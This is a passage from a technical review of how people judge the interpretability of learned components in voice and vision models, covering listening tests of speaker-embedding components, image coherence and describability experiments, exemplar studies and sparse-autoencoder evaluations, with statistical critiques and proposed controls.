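| Median accuracy per component | 56.3% | 46.7% | 84.8% |
| Components above 70% | 4 of 35 | 0 of 35 | 32 of 35 |
| Components above 80% | 1 of 35 | 0 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
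| Range over participants | 51.6–71.6% | 40.2–58.8% | 73.7–91.6% |

LISE's lead is large and doesn't depend on a few good components or a few participants with unusually good hearing. The worst participant on LISE did better than the best participant on PCA. Most of LISE's components scored between 73% and 90%.

Some of the published figures contain errors. Wu and colleagues report 32 of 35 components as 94.2%, but the correct figure is 91.4%. They give the range for PCA's components as 51–69%, although four exceeded 70%; perhaps they meant the middle of the distribution. The participant score of 40.2% for the binary method cannot come from 95 judgements, because 38 correct answers would give 40.0% and 39 would give 41.1%. It is also unclear whether the same 25 people heard all three methods, since the paper refers both to "the same 25 participants" and to "their assigned method". None of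 this casts doubt on a gap as large as 25 percentage points, but the raw answers would resolve these questions.

Some participants volunteered descriptions of what the Type A speakers had in common, and Wu and colleagues print these for the five components with the highest accuracy. Participants sorted every candidate correctly on C9, which one of them described as a "slower-paced female". They were 97% accurate on both C27 ("deep resonant voice") and C21 (a young woman speaking fast), and 94% accurate on both C18 (a bright, youthful woman's voice) and C19 (a man with a creaky voice).

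### Why PCA scored lower

Wu and colleagues attribute PCA's low score to its negative weights, which let components offset each other and so make it harder to hear which one causes a difference. This explanation doesn't fit the test very well. Components offset each other when they are added together to rebuild an embedding, but the participants heard real recordings of speakers ranked on one component at a time. And because PCA's directions are orthogonal, no other component can cancel a speaker's position on the one being tested.

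The low end of a PCA component means something different from the low end of a LISE component. PCA subtracts the average voice first, so a strongly negative value marks the opposite extreme, while a LISE weight of zero means only that something is absent. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) give a good example of a component that is meaningful at both ends. They applied PCA to WavLM, a speech model trained without labels, and found that the component with the most variance tracked pitch and the speaker's sex. Moving a recording along this component and resynthesising it shifted the average pitch anywhere between 100 and 300 Hz.

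"Non-Type A" is a poor name for one end of such a component, but the contrast should be very easy to hear. If anything, having opposites at the two ends ought to favour PCA. LISE's low end may be an arbitrary mix of speakers, because if more than six have a weight of zero, the "bottom three" are whichever speakers the software lists last. Wu and colleagues don't report how many ties there were.

A more likely reason for the low score is that PCA puts the most obvious differences into its first few components. *Personalized Voice Synthesis through Human-in-the-Loop Coordinate Descent* (2024) applied PCA to ECAPA-TDNN embeddings of 2,293 speakers. The first few components mainly tracked pitch, and the top 16 accounted for over 75% of the variance. In a set of 35, the other 19 would share less than a quarter of the variance, or under 1.4% each on average. *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous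 Text-to-Speech Voices* (2022) found that PCA moved most of the information about the speaker's sex, which had been scattered across the original embedding's dimensions, into the first two components. Participants who had already used pitch and sex to sort the first few components would have had to sort the rest by something subtler.

In *Interpreting the Dimensions of Speaker Embedding Space*, Huckvale found that the lower principal components of ECAPA-TDNN embeddings of 10,000 speakers captured little variance and behaved differently for men and women. If a high value goes with one quality in men's voices and another in women's, three reference clips that include both sexes will give the participant conflicting evidence about what the component represents.

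Because LISE is non-negative, it cannot give men and women opposite signs on a single component. It probably has to spread the difference over several components, some for kinds of female voice and some for kinds of male voice. Participants would then have an easy cue on many LISE components, but on only one or two PCA components. If so, non-negativity explains the gap, but for a reason less favourable to LISE than the one Wu and colleagues give.

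Two checks would help decide between the explanations. The first is to break down the existing answers by PCA component. If variance is the reason, accuracy should be high for the first few components and close to 50% for the rest. The second is a new test that cuts each PCA component at zero and compares each half with voices near the average, so that PCA has the same one-sided format as LISE. Higher scores on this test would mean that the format was part of the problem.

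### Why the binary attributes scored at chance

The binary method is an autoencoder that converts negative values to 0 and positive ones to 1. An extra term in its loss controls how many speakers share each attribute. Ben-Amor developed it for forensic work, where a court might want to know which attributes contributed to the conclusion that two recordings match. Ben-Amor did not claim that the attributes would make sense to untrained listeners, and lists "a lack of a higher-level interpretation for non-experts in phonetics" as a weakness of the attribute descriptions.

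Wu and colleagues argue that spreading a voice over 512 on-off dimensions makes each one too narrow to hear. They may be right, but they tested only the 35 dimensions whose individual removal most harmed verification, and this choice could have excluded the audible ones. When several dimensions carry the same information, removing one does little harm because the others make up for it. A speaker's sex is the sort of information that several dimensions might share, so the selection could have missed the attributes that people would find easiest to hear.

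There is some evidence that such attributes exist. Millot, Ponchard and colleagues (2025), in *Using gender, phonation and age to interpret automatically discovered speech attributes*, studied an earlier extractor in the same line of work, with 206 attributes. They trained decision trees, which classify a clip by a series of yes-or-no questions, on recordings of French speakers. With the five most useful attributes, two questions were enough to identify the speaker's sex in 88% of the test clips. The trees did much worse at classifying voices as creaky, breathy or neither, reaching 49% with all the attributes, where guessing would give 33%. A listening test that included the sex-related attributes should therefore beat 50%, at least on those. Testing a random sample of the 512 dimensions, or all of them with fewer participants each, would show whether the selection explained the poor result.

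Ranking is the other weak point. LISE's continuous weights pick out the most extreme voices among 5,994, which zeros and ones can't do. Wu and colleagues don't report whether they converted each speaker's averaged embedding into zeros and ones or averaged the zeros and ones over a speaker's clips. The first method would put all the speakers into two enormous ties, so the "top three" would be three arbitrary speakers with the attribute. The second would give a finer ranking, but there could still be many ties at either end. Either way, the binary method may have been tested on typical examples and LISE on its best ones. A fairer test would rank speakers by the value that the autoencoder computes just before rounding, or would play randomly chosen speakers from the upper and lower halves for both methods.

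An attribute can also be present in one recording of a person and missing from the next. Ben-Amor's scoring formula includes a term for this, called drop-out. The participants heard one clip per speaker, and a speaker who usually has an attribute may lack it in that clip. Choosing clips by their own values instead of the speaker's average would prevent this. (It would be a fairer test of LISE as well, whose weights also come from averages.)

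Wu and colleagues had to rebuild the binary method on their own embeddings, and their version has a higher EER than the original, 3.34% against 2.22%. But the original started from better embeddings, with an EER of 1.37%, and its EER rose by a larger proportion than the rebuilt version's did. There is no sign that the rebuilt version was a poor copy. Anyone who doubts this can repeat the test with the trained model in Inria's public toolkit, *Binary-Attribute representation extraction*.

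The chance-level score is good evidence that people couldn't recognise these 35 dimensions from these clips, but weak evidence that on-off attributes are inaudible in general.

### Could participants have sorted by sex alone?

Four of the five printed descriptions mention the speaker's sex, and the fifth, "deep resonant voice", suggests a man. These are the five components with the highest accuracy, and they may not be typical, because an easy cue such as sex would raise a component's accuracy. Still, it would be useful to know how accurate a participant could be using that cue alone.

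People are very good at identifying a speaker's sex by ear. In *Gender and vocal production mode discrimination using the high frequencies*, seven listeners were right 94.8% of the time when they heard only the high-frequency part of speech. *Speaker Sex Perception from Spontaneous and Volitional Nonverbal Vocalizations* cites a finding that listeners can identify sex from a piece of vowel lasting less than two vibrations of the vocal folds.

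Suppose that a share $s$ of the components have women at one end and men at the other, that participants sort these by sex with 95% accuracy, and that they guess on all the others. To reach LISE's overall score we need

$$0.95\,s+0.5\,(1-s)=0.839,$$

which gives $s\approx0.75$, or about 26 of the 35 components. That is a lot, but it isn't absurd for a method that may use several components for each sex.

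The speaker's sex can serve as a cue even when only one end of a component is all male or all female. *VoxCeleb2* (Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman, 2018) reports that 61% of the speakers in its collection are male. Suppose a component's high end is all female and its low end is a random sample of the collection. A participant who identifies sex perfectly and calls every woman "Type A" will be right on all the high voices and 61% of the low ones. With equal numbers of high and low voices, the score is $\tfrac12(1+0.61)$, or about 80%. If the high end is all male, the same strategy of labelling by sex scores $\tfrac12(1+0.39)$, or about 70%. A participant who judged only by sex could therefore put many components over the 70% mark.

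However, the descriptions also mention pace, age and creakiness, so at least some participants noticed more than the speaker's sex. They could still have sorted the voices by sex.

The control is to rank men and women separately and use voices of only one sex for each component. The roughly 3,700 men and 2,300 women provide enough candidates. If listeners can still sort female voices by C9, then the label "slower-paced" was helping them, but if their accuracy falls to 50%, they had only been distinguishing women from men. Chung and colleagues applied a similar control to machines years ago, using a verification test in which both speakers in every pair have the same nationality and gender. Matching voices by sex would not show whether C18 and C21 sound different from each other, so the cross-component test described above is still necessary.

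Wu and colleagues could run another check without participants by listing the sex of every speaker they played and computing the score a listener would have got on each component by sorting the speakers perfectly by sex. Outsiders can do only half of this, because the published samples for each component include the three highest speakers but not the lowest.

### Language and recording conditions

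Wu and colleagues noticed that three of the 35 components capture language patterns instead of characteristics of the voice. All the voices came from VoxCeleb2, which is far from English-only, although they describe VoxCeleb as "an assumed English-only dataset" in which some speakers use other languages. Chung and colleagues call VoxCeleb2 multilingual, with speakers of 145 nationalities, of whom 29% are from the United States. *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction* (2022) describes an attempt to extract the English part with a speech recogniser, keeping a clip only if more than 60% of the recognised words were valid English. The filter kept 1,326 of 2,442 hours. Some of the rejected clips were no doubt noisy English, but other languages clearly make up a substantial part of the collection.

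The three components that Wu and colleagues identified can't account for the overall result, because the other 32 would still average about 82% even if every participant had sorted those three perfectly. The greater worry is that other components may partly track language, or track accent, without anyone having flagged them. Wu and colleagues suggest repeating the work on strictly monolingual data, which would settle whether people can sort the voices without that cue. Using bilingual speakers would test the components more directly. If a component's weight changes whenever the same person switches language, the component at least partly tracks language.

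The recordings also differ in ways unrelated to the speaker. VoxCeleb2 includes red-carpet interviews, outdoor stadiums, quiet studios and shaky hand-held videos, with background chatter and varied room acoustics. Speaker embeddings capture some of this variation. In *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors* (2019), Raj, Snyder and colleagues trained simple classifiers on x-vectors and found that they contain information about the recording channel and the spoken content. *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (2026) lists background noise, recording conditions, the exact words and the placement of pauses among the unwanted information in a 2,048-number ECAPA-TDNN embedding. That embedding is more than ten times as long as the one Wu and colleagues used, so it can hold more of this information. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review, warns that a change of microphone, transmission channel or noise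 environment could shift the embeddings.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks* (2022) concluded that the embeddings it examined hold little information about the type of acoustic scene. Wu and colleagues also averaged over all of a speaker's clips, which in VoxCeleb2 come from 25 different videos on average, so noise that varies from video to video should largely cancel out. Noise that recurs across a speaker's videos would remain, as with a football manager who is always interviewed beside a pitch, or an actor whose interviews all date from the era of analogue tape.

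None of the five printed descriptions mentions recording conditions, but some of the 30 other components may reflect them. To check, researchers could cut the speech out of the clips and play participants only the background from the pauses. If participants can still sort the clips better than chance, the component partly reflects recording conditions. Researchers could also digitally add stadium noise or telephone distortion to a clean recording and see whether its component weights change.

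### The voices in the middle

The participants heard speakers from only the first six and last six places of each ranking, which is 12 out of 5,994 speakers, or 0.2%. Playing the extremes is a sensible way to test whether a component has any audible meaning, because differences should be easiest to hear there. But the argument for continuous weights was that voices differ by degrees, and nobody has yet tested whether LISE's weights follow those degrees. A component could have a few very creaky voices at the top and, below them, a long ranking that no listener could make sense of.

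To find out, researchers could keep the same reference clips and draw the candidates from progressively lower in the ranking, for example at the 99th, 90th and 75th percentiles, or ask people to put several voices in order and compare their order with the weights. Ideally the voices would be new, because LISE learned its components from the same speakers it was tested on. PCA had the same advantage, but the result still might not carry over to other speakers. The older VoxCeleb1 collection would be a convenient source, since none of its 1,251 speakers are in the part of VoxCeleb2 that LISE learned from. A gradual fall in accuracy as the weights get closer together would show that listeners can hear the difference between a weight of 0.6 and one of 0.3. If accuracy instead drops sharply just below the top of the ranking, LISE has found memorable groups of voices, but its weights are of little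 use for describing voices outside those groups.

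## Recognising a component from examples

Wu and colleagues' listeners learned each component from six labelled clips and then sorted new voices that were almost as extreme. Researchers in computer vision have run similar tests on far more components. They have also varied how closely the wrong answers resemble the right ones and how strongly the right answers activate the component. The voice study kept both fixed, and both make a large difference to the score.

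### A definition of coherence

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, tested whether people could learn groups of images that a network had formed without human labels. Earlier researchers had shown people such a group and asked what, if anything, the images had in common. The answers depended on each participant's opinion, so Laina and colleagues designed a task with a correct answer. A participant studies ten images from the group, then picks which of two new images belongs to it.

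Let $X_c$ be the images in cluster $c$. Each trial randomly selects a reference set $R$ of ten images from $X_c$, another member $x_0$, a foil $x_1$ from outside the cluster, and a participant $h$. A coin toss $z$, which is 0 or 1, decides the order of the two new images. The participant sees $R$ and the pair $(x_z, x_{1-z})$, and answers 0 to pick the left image or 1 to pick the right one. The coherence of the cluster is the probability that the participant picks the member:

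$$C(X_c)=P\big(h(R,x_z,x_{1-z})=z\big).$$

Someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average. Participants don't have to describe what the ten images have in common. Another version of the experiment used a written description instead of the images. The definition also works for a neuron or a direction, provided the researcher sets a threshold above which an input counts as a member.

Seeing two images together makes the task easier than judging one at a time. In signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, each input gives the participant a noisy impression of how well it fits. If $d$ is the average difference between members and foils, measured in standard deviations of the noise, an unbiased participant's accuracy is $\Phi(d/2)$ for single inputs and $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$ for pairs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. LISE's 83.9% corresponds to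 $d\approx1.98$ if listeners judged each voice separately, and the same listeners would score about 92% on pairs. The true difference is probably smaller, because listeners could compare the candidates for a component. Even so, a coherence score and a sorting score are not on the same scale.

### Random foils and similar foils

Laina and colleagues tested clusters from two methods, SeLa and MoCo, both applied to ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. Neither method used those categories. SeLa sorts images into 3,000 clusters as it learns. MoCo learns only an embedding, so Laina and colleagues divided it into 3,000 clusters themselves.

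They grouped the clusters by purity, which measures how well a cluster matches a single ImageNet category:

$$\Pi(X_c)=1-\frac{H}{\log 1000},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the category labels in the cluster. Purity is 1 if every image has the same label and 0 if the labels are spread evenly over all 1,000 categories. A purity of 0.7 is equivalent to an even spread over about 8 categories, and 0.4 to an even spread over about 63. For each method, Laina and colleagues sampled ten clusters in each purity range and made 20 pairs of images per cluster. Three workers judged each pair, which gives 600 answers per range.

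| Purity | SeLa, random foils | SeLa, similar foils | MoCo, random foils | MoCo, similar foils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 89.8% | 56.8% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2% | 60.0% | 93.8% | 63.2% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 98.8% | 64.7% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0% | 65.3% | 100.0% | 63.5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8% | 63.8% | 99.5% | 64.3% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 74.8% |

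A random foil could be any image outside the cluster. With these foils, participants scored between 94% and 100% in every purity range above 0.4, and 99.0% on a sample of ImageNet's own categories. They did worse on the least pure clusters, which often consisted of blurry or grainy pictures. They did very well on clusters of middling purity, so people could recognise groups that ImageNet's labels don't capture. One cluster consisted of babies, for example, but its most common label was "bassinet", so a researcher who relied on the labels alone would have underrated it.

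Similar foils came from the cluster whose average representation was closest to that of the cluster being tested. With these foils, scores fell to between 55% and 75%, averaging about 64% for both methods.

To see why the scores with random foils are so high, take a cluster of dogs asleep on grass, and suppose that a tenth of all the images outside it show dogs. A participant who has noticed only that the reference images show dogs will be right whenever the foil isn't a dog, and will guess when it is. That gives an accuracy of

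$$1-\tfrac12(0.1)=95\%.$$

Someone who understood exactly what the cluster contains might score 100%. But a broad idea of a cluster is enough to tell it from images in general, so testing with random foils shows little about whether people have understood anything specific to it. The example is realistic, since Laina and colleagues found that both methods tended to group dogs by fur, colour, surroundings and activity instead of breed.

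If the foil comes from a cluster of dogs running on grass, a participant who has only noticed "dog" scores 50%. To do better, they have to notice a detail that distinguishes the two clusters. Similar foils test for this specific understanding, and participants mostly showed only a little of it.

Laina and colleagues warn against judging coherence by similar foils alone, because several pure clusters scored poorly even though they were easy to interpret. There were three times as many clusters as ImageNet categories, so a cluster's nearest neighbour often contained much the same thing. SeLa, for example, had one cluster of close-up portraits of snow leopards and another of full-body views. Someone who labelled either one "snow leopard" would be right about its contents, but would be mistaken to assume that it was the network's only cluster of snow leopards.

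The reference set may also have made these details hard to notice, because it contained only members and no labelled images from the neighbouring cluster. Someone who sees ten portraits of snow leopards has no particular reason to think that the framing matters. Labelled examples from both clusters, as in the cross-component test for voices described earlier, would make the difference easier to find. If participants still scored near 50%, that would be much stronger evidence that they could not see it.

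The low scores seem to have come from participants being mostly unsure, rather than from a rule that they shared and the model didn't, as with the intruder *taxis*. Laina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 when agreement is no better than chance. With random foils, alpha was at least 0.86 in every purity range above 0.4. With similar foils, it was between 0.07 and 0.52.

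The lowest score, 55.3%, has a 95% confidence interval of 51.3% to 59.4%, which lies just above chance. But the calculation treats the 600 answers as independent, although they concern only ten clusters, so the uncertainty about other clusters of the same kind is larger.

### Natural and synthetic examples

Unlike membership of a cluster, a neuron's response to an image is a matter of degree. The usual way to explain a neuron is to show the images that activate it most, either photographs from a collection or synthetic images from feature visualisation, the procedure that Geirhos and colleagues later showed how to sabotage. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues compared how well the two kinds of image helped people predict a network's behaviour.

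The network was GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, and the components were its feature maps. A feature map applies one pattern detector at every position in an image, and its activation here is the average over all positions. One side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated the feature map, and the other showed nine with the lowest activations. Two new photographs, called queries, appeared in the middle, one from each extreme. Participants had to pick the query with the higher activation.

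Ten people took part in the main experiment. They were right 92% of the time with natural reference images, 82% with synthetic ones, and close to 50% with no reference images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images. The result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the natural images only as a baseline.

In a follow-up that confirmed the result, 23 participants scored 91% with natural images and 72% with synthetic ones. Participants experienced with such networks did no better than laypeople. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, the scores fell to 73% and 64%, so the extra examples helped much more with natural images than with synthetic ones.

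One objection is that natural reference images have an unfair advantage when the queries are also natural. Borowski and colleagues reply that the explanation is meant to help people understand what the network does with natural images. Advocates of feature visualisation claim that it isolates the feature a unit responds to, such as feathers without the bird. If so, it should help with photographs as well. The reply is convincing as long as the claim concerns natural images.

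Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, to find the best performance possible with the explanations. They caution that the results may not hold for queries with less extreme activations.

### From extreme examples to ordinary ones

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) took up that question in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, after running the easy task on a much larger scale. They tested 767 units (neurons or feature maps) from nine models and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their checks for attention and other problems. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million.

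Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model when they saw natural reference images. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than natural ones for every model that Zimmermann and colleagues tested with both.

Some of the 80% has little to do with recognising the component, because participants also saw the images that activated the unit least and could reject a query that resembled those. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues measured this effect for two of the nine models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) by replacing the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. If recognition were the only way to succeed, participants would have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32.

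In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But ResNet-50 could have gained at most 40 points over its baseline, and ViT-B/32 at most 46.4. Each gained about 57% of what was possible, so by that measure they are tied. The control shows that the raw scores of different models are not strictly comparable, but it doesn't show which of these two is easier to interpret.

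The original queries were also very unusual images. The strongly activating references and queries came from roughly the 200 photographs that activated the unit most, out of ImageNet's 1.28 million. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme queries for ResNet-50 and a second ResNet-50 trained on captioned images. They still took the reference images from the extremes, but took the strong query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and made the weak query correspondingly less extreme.

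Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the queries got harder. With synthetic reference images, it was close to chance at the 99th percentile, and Zimmermann and colleagues didn't try those images with harder queries. A unit's high score on the easy task did not guarantee a high score on the harder ones. Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this part of the study were tested at every level of difficulty, but those 63 show the same decline.

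The move to the 99th percentile is a larger step than Zimmermann and colleagues suggest when they describe it as making the task only slightly harder. Nearly 13,000 photographs activate the unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile does. If the activations followed a normal distribution, the 200th strongest photograph would be 3.6 standard deviations above the average, the 99th percentile 2.3, the 95th 1.6 and the 85th 1.0. The queries therefore activate the unit much less strongly, and we should expect some loss of accuracy even if people have understood the unit correctly. Still, the result shows that people who study a unit's strongest examples can predict its response to more ordinary photographs only to a limited extent.

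The harder task could be unfair, because weaker activations can reflect a different behaviour. Suppose a unit responds strongly to feathers and moderately to ferns. The reference images would show only feathers, so participants who then saw a fern could not know that it was the right answer. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that separate behaviours should produce separate peaks in the distribution of the unit's activations, but they found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. They therefore expect the moderate activations to reflect the same behaviour as the strong ones.

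This reply weakens the objection but does not refute it. The distributions they show are for 15 units of GoogLeNet, but the harder tests used the two ResNet-50 models. A distribution with a single peak can also contain two behaviours. If two equally large groups of images have normally distributed activations with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their combined distribution has a single peak whenever the averages are no more than $2\sigma$ apart. A small group of feather images at the top of a large distribution might not produce a visible peak.

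A more direct way to answer the critic is to take the reference images from the same percentile as the queries. If accuracy recovers, people can recognise what the weaker images have in common, and the strongest images didn't show it. If accuracy doesn't recover, people probably can't see what makes the unit respond moderately. In either case, the strongest images don't fully explain the unit.

The near-chance scores with synthetic images might be partly the fault of the images themselves. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the older method of feature visualisation fills its images with too much fine detail when applied to modern networks. Their alternative, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, each of which has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). People recognise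 objects mainly by the phases. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average for natural photographs and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$. The finished image is

$$x^*=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi^*}\big),$$

where $\mathcal F^{-1}$ adds the waves together and $\varphi^*$ are the phases that activate the unit most, averaged over random crops and added noise.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO's images and the older kind on 174 people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and predicted which would activate a unit more. They did better with MACO's images than with the older ones, which were not significantly better than no images. Of the three networks tested, ViT, the only transformer, was the hardest to understand.

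The method used to produce synthetic images may therefore explain some of their earlier failures. But Fel and colleagues did not include natural reference images, so their experiment doesn't overturn Borowski and colleagues' result. The units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a category such as "white shark", and a category is probably easier to depict than whatever a unit in the middle of a network responds to. Fel and colleagues also didn't vary how strongly the queries activated the unit, so nobody knows whether better visualisations would prevent the drop in accuracy.

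### Newer tests with sparse autoencoders

All of these experiments tested the models' own units, mostly in networks that are several years old. A low score might mean that a unit mixes several concepts, in which case a sparse autoencoder could produce components that are easier to recognise. Few vision studies have yet tested such components with people. Participants in the CLIP study described earlier judged which of two sets of images was more focused, but didn't predict anything about a new image.

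In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), Colin and colleagues compared neurons with learned components and found that testing neurons can hide differences between models, because some models mix more concepts into each neuron than others do. In a newer study, they asked for predictions about components from six vision transformers. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a component, with heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image made with MACO. They then clicked where they expected the component to be active in a new photograph. There was no foil, so they couldn't succeed by elimination.

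The test used one randomly chosen photograph from each of 559 broad categories. For each photograph, Colin and colleagues tested the three components that mattered most to the model's classification, even if the photograph was not one of a component's strongest examples. This makes the test more representative of how the model ordinarily uses its components than a test on the top 200 images.

To score a click, let $p$ be the proportion of the photograph's pixels with activations no higher than at the clicked spot, and $p_\mu$ the proportion with activations no higher than the average. The score is

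$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2mm] \dfrac12+\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and a click where the activation is exactly average scores 0.5. Multiplied by 100, the median scores were:

| Model | Training | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | with category labels | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | with category labels | 80.3 |
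| CLIP | with captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | with captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 |

These numbers are not percentages of correct answers, so they can't be compared with the 80% from the earlier experiments. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicking doesn't generally produce that score. For a random click, $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the expected score works out as

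$$0.75-0.5\,p_\mu.$$

If a component is active only in a small area, most pixels are below the average. With $p_\mu=0.8$, for example, random clicking scores 0.35. The chance score is therefore lower when activations are concentrated than when they are diffuse.

Colin and colleagues found that models with more concentrated components had higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91 over the six models. The uneven chance level would tend to weaken this correlation, so it can't explain it. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable relationship of this kind among the individual units of their models. A more serious problem is that people may click on the main object in a photograph whatever the explanation shows, and many components may be active there. Scores from participants who click without having seen an explanation would be a better baseline.

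In this experiment, people could evidently locate many components that might be accidents of a single training run rather than stable features of the model. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different random starting point. The share of components with a close match in the second autoencoder ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. Leaving out the components without a match changed each model's median score by at most 3.3 points.

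Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, went further and asked people to estimate how strongly a component would activate. Sixteen participants studied images for two sparse-autoencoder components, one that responds to branches and one to water. They wrote down what they thought each component responded to, then predicted its response to different parts of new images on a scale from 0 to 2.

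Most participants identified the concepts correctly, but their predictions were much less accurate. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. A correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Participants also differed widely, especially on water. The component was inactive throughout six of the test images, and only seven of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

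Two components are too few for a general conclusion, but the result fits the earlier experiments with neurons, in which people could recognise a unit's strongest examples but not predict its weaker responses.

### How one component can score 95%, 70% or 55%

The effects of foils and activation range are easiest to see in a single design. Suppose the clips that most strongly activate a component of a voice model all sound creaky. Listeners hear ten of these clips as a reference set, then hear two new clips and pick the one that fits the set. Suppose also that they all choose the clip that sounds creaky, and guess if both do or neither does.

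Let $a$ be the share of right answers that sound creaky and $b$ the share of foils that do. Expected accuracy then follows the same formula as for the listener who judged voices only by the speaker's apparent sex:

$$\tfrac12(1+a-b).$$

The researcher can take the right answers from the top of the ranking, where every clip sounds creaky ($a=1$), or from around the 85th percentile, where 70% do ($a=0.7$). The foils always come from the lower half of this component's ranking. They can be random clips from that half, of which 10% sound creaky ($b=0.1$), or clips with high activations on the most similar component. If that component responds to low, rough voices, perhaps 60% of those foils sound creaky ($b=0.6$).

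| Right answers from | Random foils | Foils from the most similar component |
|---|---|---|
| the top of the ranking | 95% | 70% |
| around the 85th percentile | 80% | 55% |

The shares are invented, but the formula shows how much the score can change while the component and the listeners' understanding of it stay the same. The 95% score supports the claim that listeners can tell the component's strongest clips from voices in general, but not the claim that the component is the model's representation of creakiness, because the neighbouring component often responds to creaky voices as well. A listener who scores 55% may hear well but be using a rule that barely distinguishes the two components at moderate activations.

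The researcher would use the same reference clips in all four conditions, with different speakers in the test clips. Each listener should hear the component in only one condition, because practice with easy pairs could affect the answers to hard ones. A fifth condition would address the critic's objection about weaker activations. It would use random foils and take both the right answers and the reference clips from around the 85th percentile. If accuracy rose well above 80%, the weaker clips would have something audible in common, such as a nasal quality, that listeners had not picked up from the strongest clips.

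## Naming a component

Listeners can recognise those creaky clips without the word "creaky", but researchers usually want a word because they search for, compare and publish components by their labels. A component's nameability is how accurately people can pick out its members from a verbal description alone.

### A description in place of the examples

Laina and colleagues measured nameability, which they call describability, in a second experiment on SeLa and MoCo clusters. They kept the pairs of images from the first experiment but replaced the ten reference images with a short description $D_c$ of the cluster $X_c$. In the notation used for coherence, the score is

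$$C(X_c,D_c)=P\big(h(D_c,x_z,x_{1-z})=z\big),$$

and guessing again gives 50%. Participants could answer only one question a day about any one cluster, so that they wouldn't learn it from the test images.

A low score can mean that the images have little in common or that the description is poor. The coherence score helps to distinguish the two. The description is at fault if people choose well after seeing examples but badly after reading it.

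People wrote one description of each cluster and software produced another. The software captioned every image separately and then chose the caption $s$ with the lowest value of

$$\bar d_{\text{in}}(s)-\bar d_{\text{out}}(s),$$

where $\bar d_{\text{in}}$ is the caption's average distance in meaning from the cluster's other captions, and $\bar d_{\text{out}}$ its average distance from the captions of all other clusters. The subtraction counts against a caption such as "organism", which may be true of the cluster but is true of many others as well.

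| Clusters | What participants received | Purity 0.3–0.4 | Average of the six higher purity ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa | ten images | 71.8% | 98% |
| SeLa | description by a person | 84.2% | 97% |
| SeLa | automatic description | 78.7% | 96% |
| MoCo | ten images | 89.8% | 98% |
| MoCo | description by a person | 78.3% | 97% |
| MoCo | automatic description | 83.7% | 96% |

Replacing the images with words lowered the score by only a point or two when purity was above 0.4. On ImageNet's own categories, the score fell from 99.0% with images to 95.6% with the category's name, perhaps because some participants didn't know the rarer names.

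In the least pure SeLa clusters, descriptions did better than examples. Laina and colleagues explain that a phrase such as "low quality photo" can be more explicit than a few pictures. Someone who sees ten blurry photographs of different things will probably look for a shared subject and may never consider the blur, which the person who wrote the description has already noticed. In the least pure MoCo clusters, examples did better. Laina and colleagues note that a description of an incoherent cluster may cover only some of its images, which would explain this result. With only ten clusters in each range, the difference between SeLa and MoCo may also depend on which clusters they happened to sample.

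All these scores come from tests with random foils. Laina and colleagues did not test the descriptions with similar foils, where participants who had seen ten images averaged about 64%. Descriptions might well work better than images there. The automatic descriptions of the two snow leopard clusters captured the difference between portraits and full-body views, so a participant who reads "close-up of a snow leopard" doesn't have to discover that the framing matters.

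### Voice qualities that people hear but cannot agree to name

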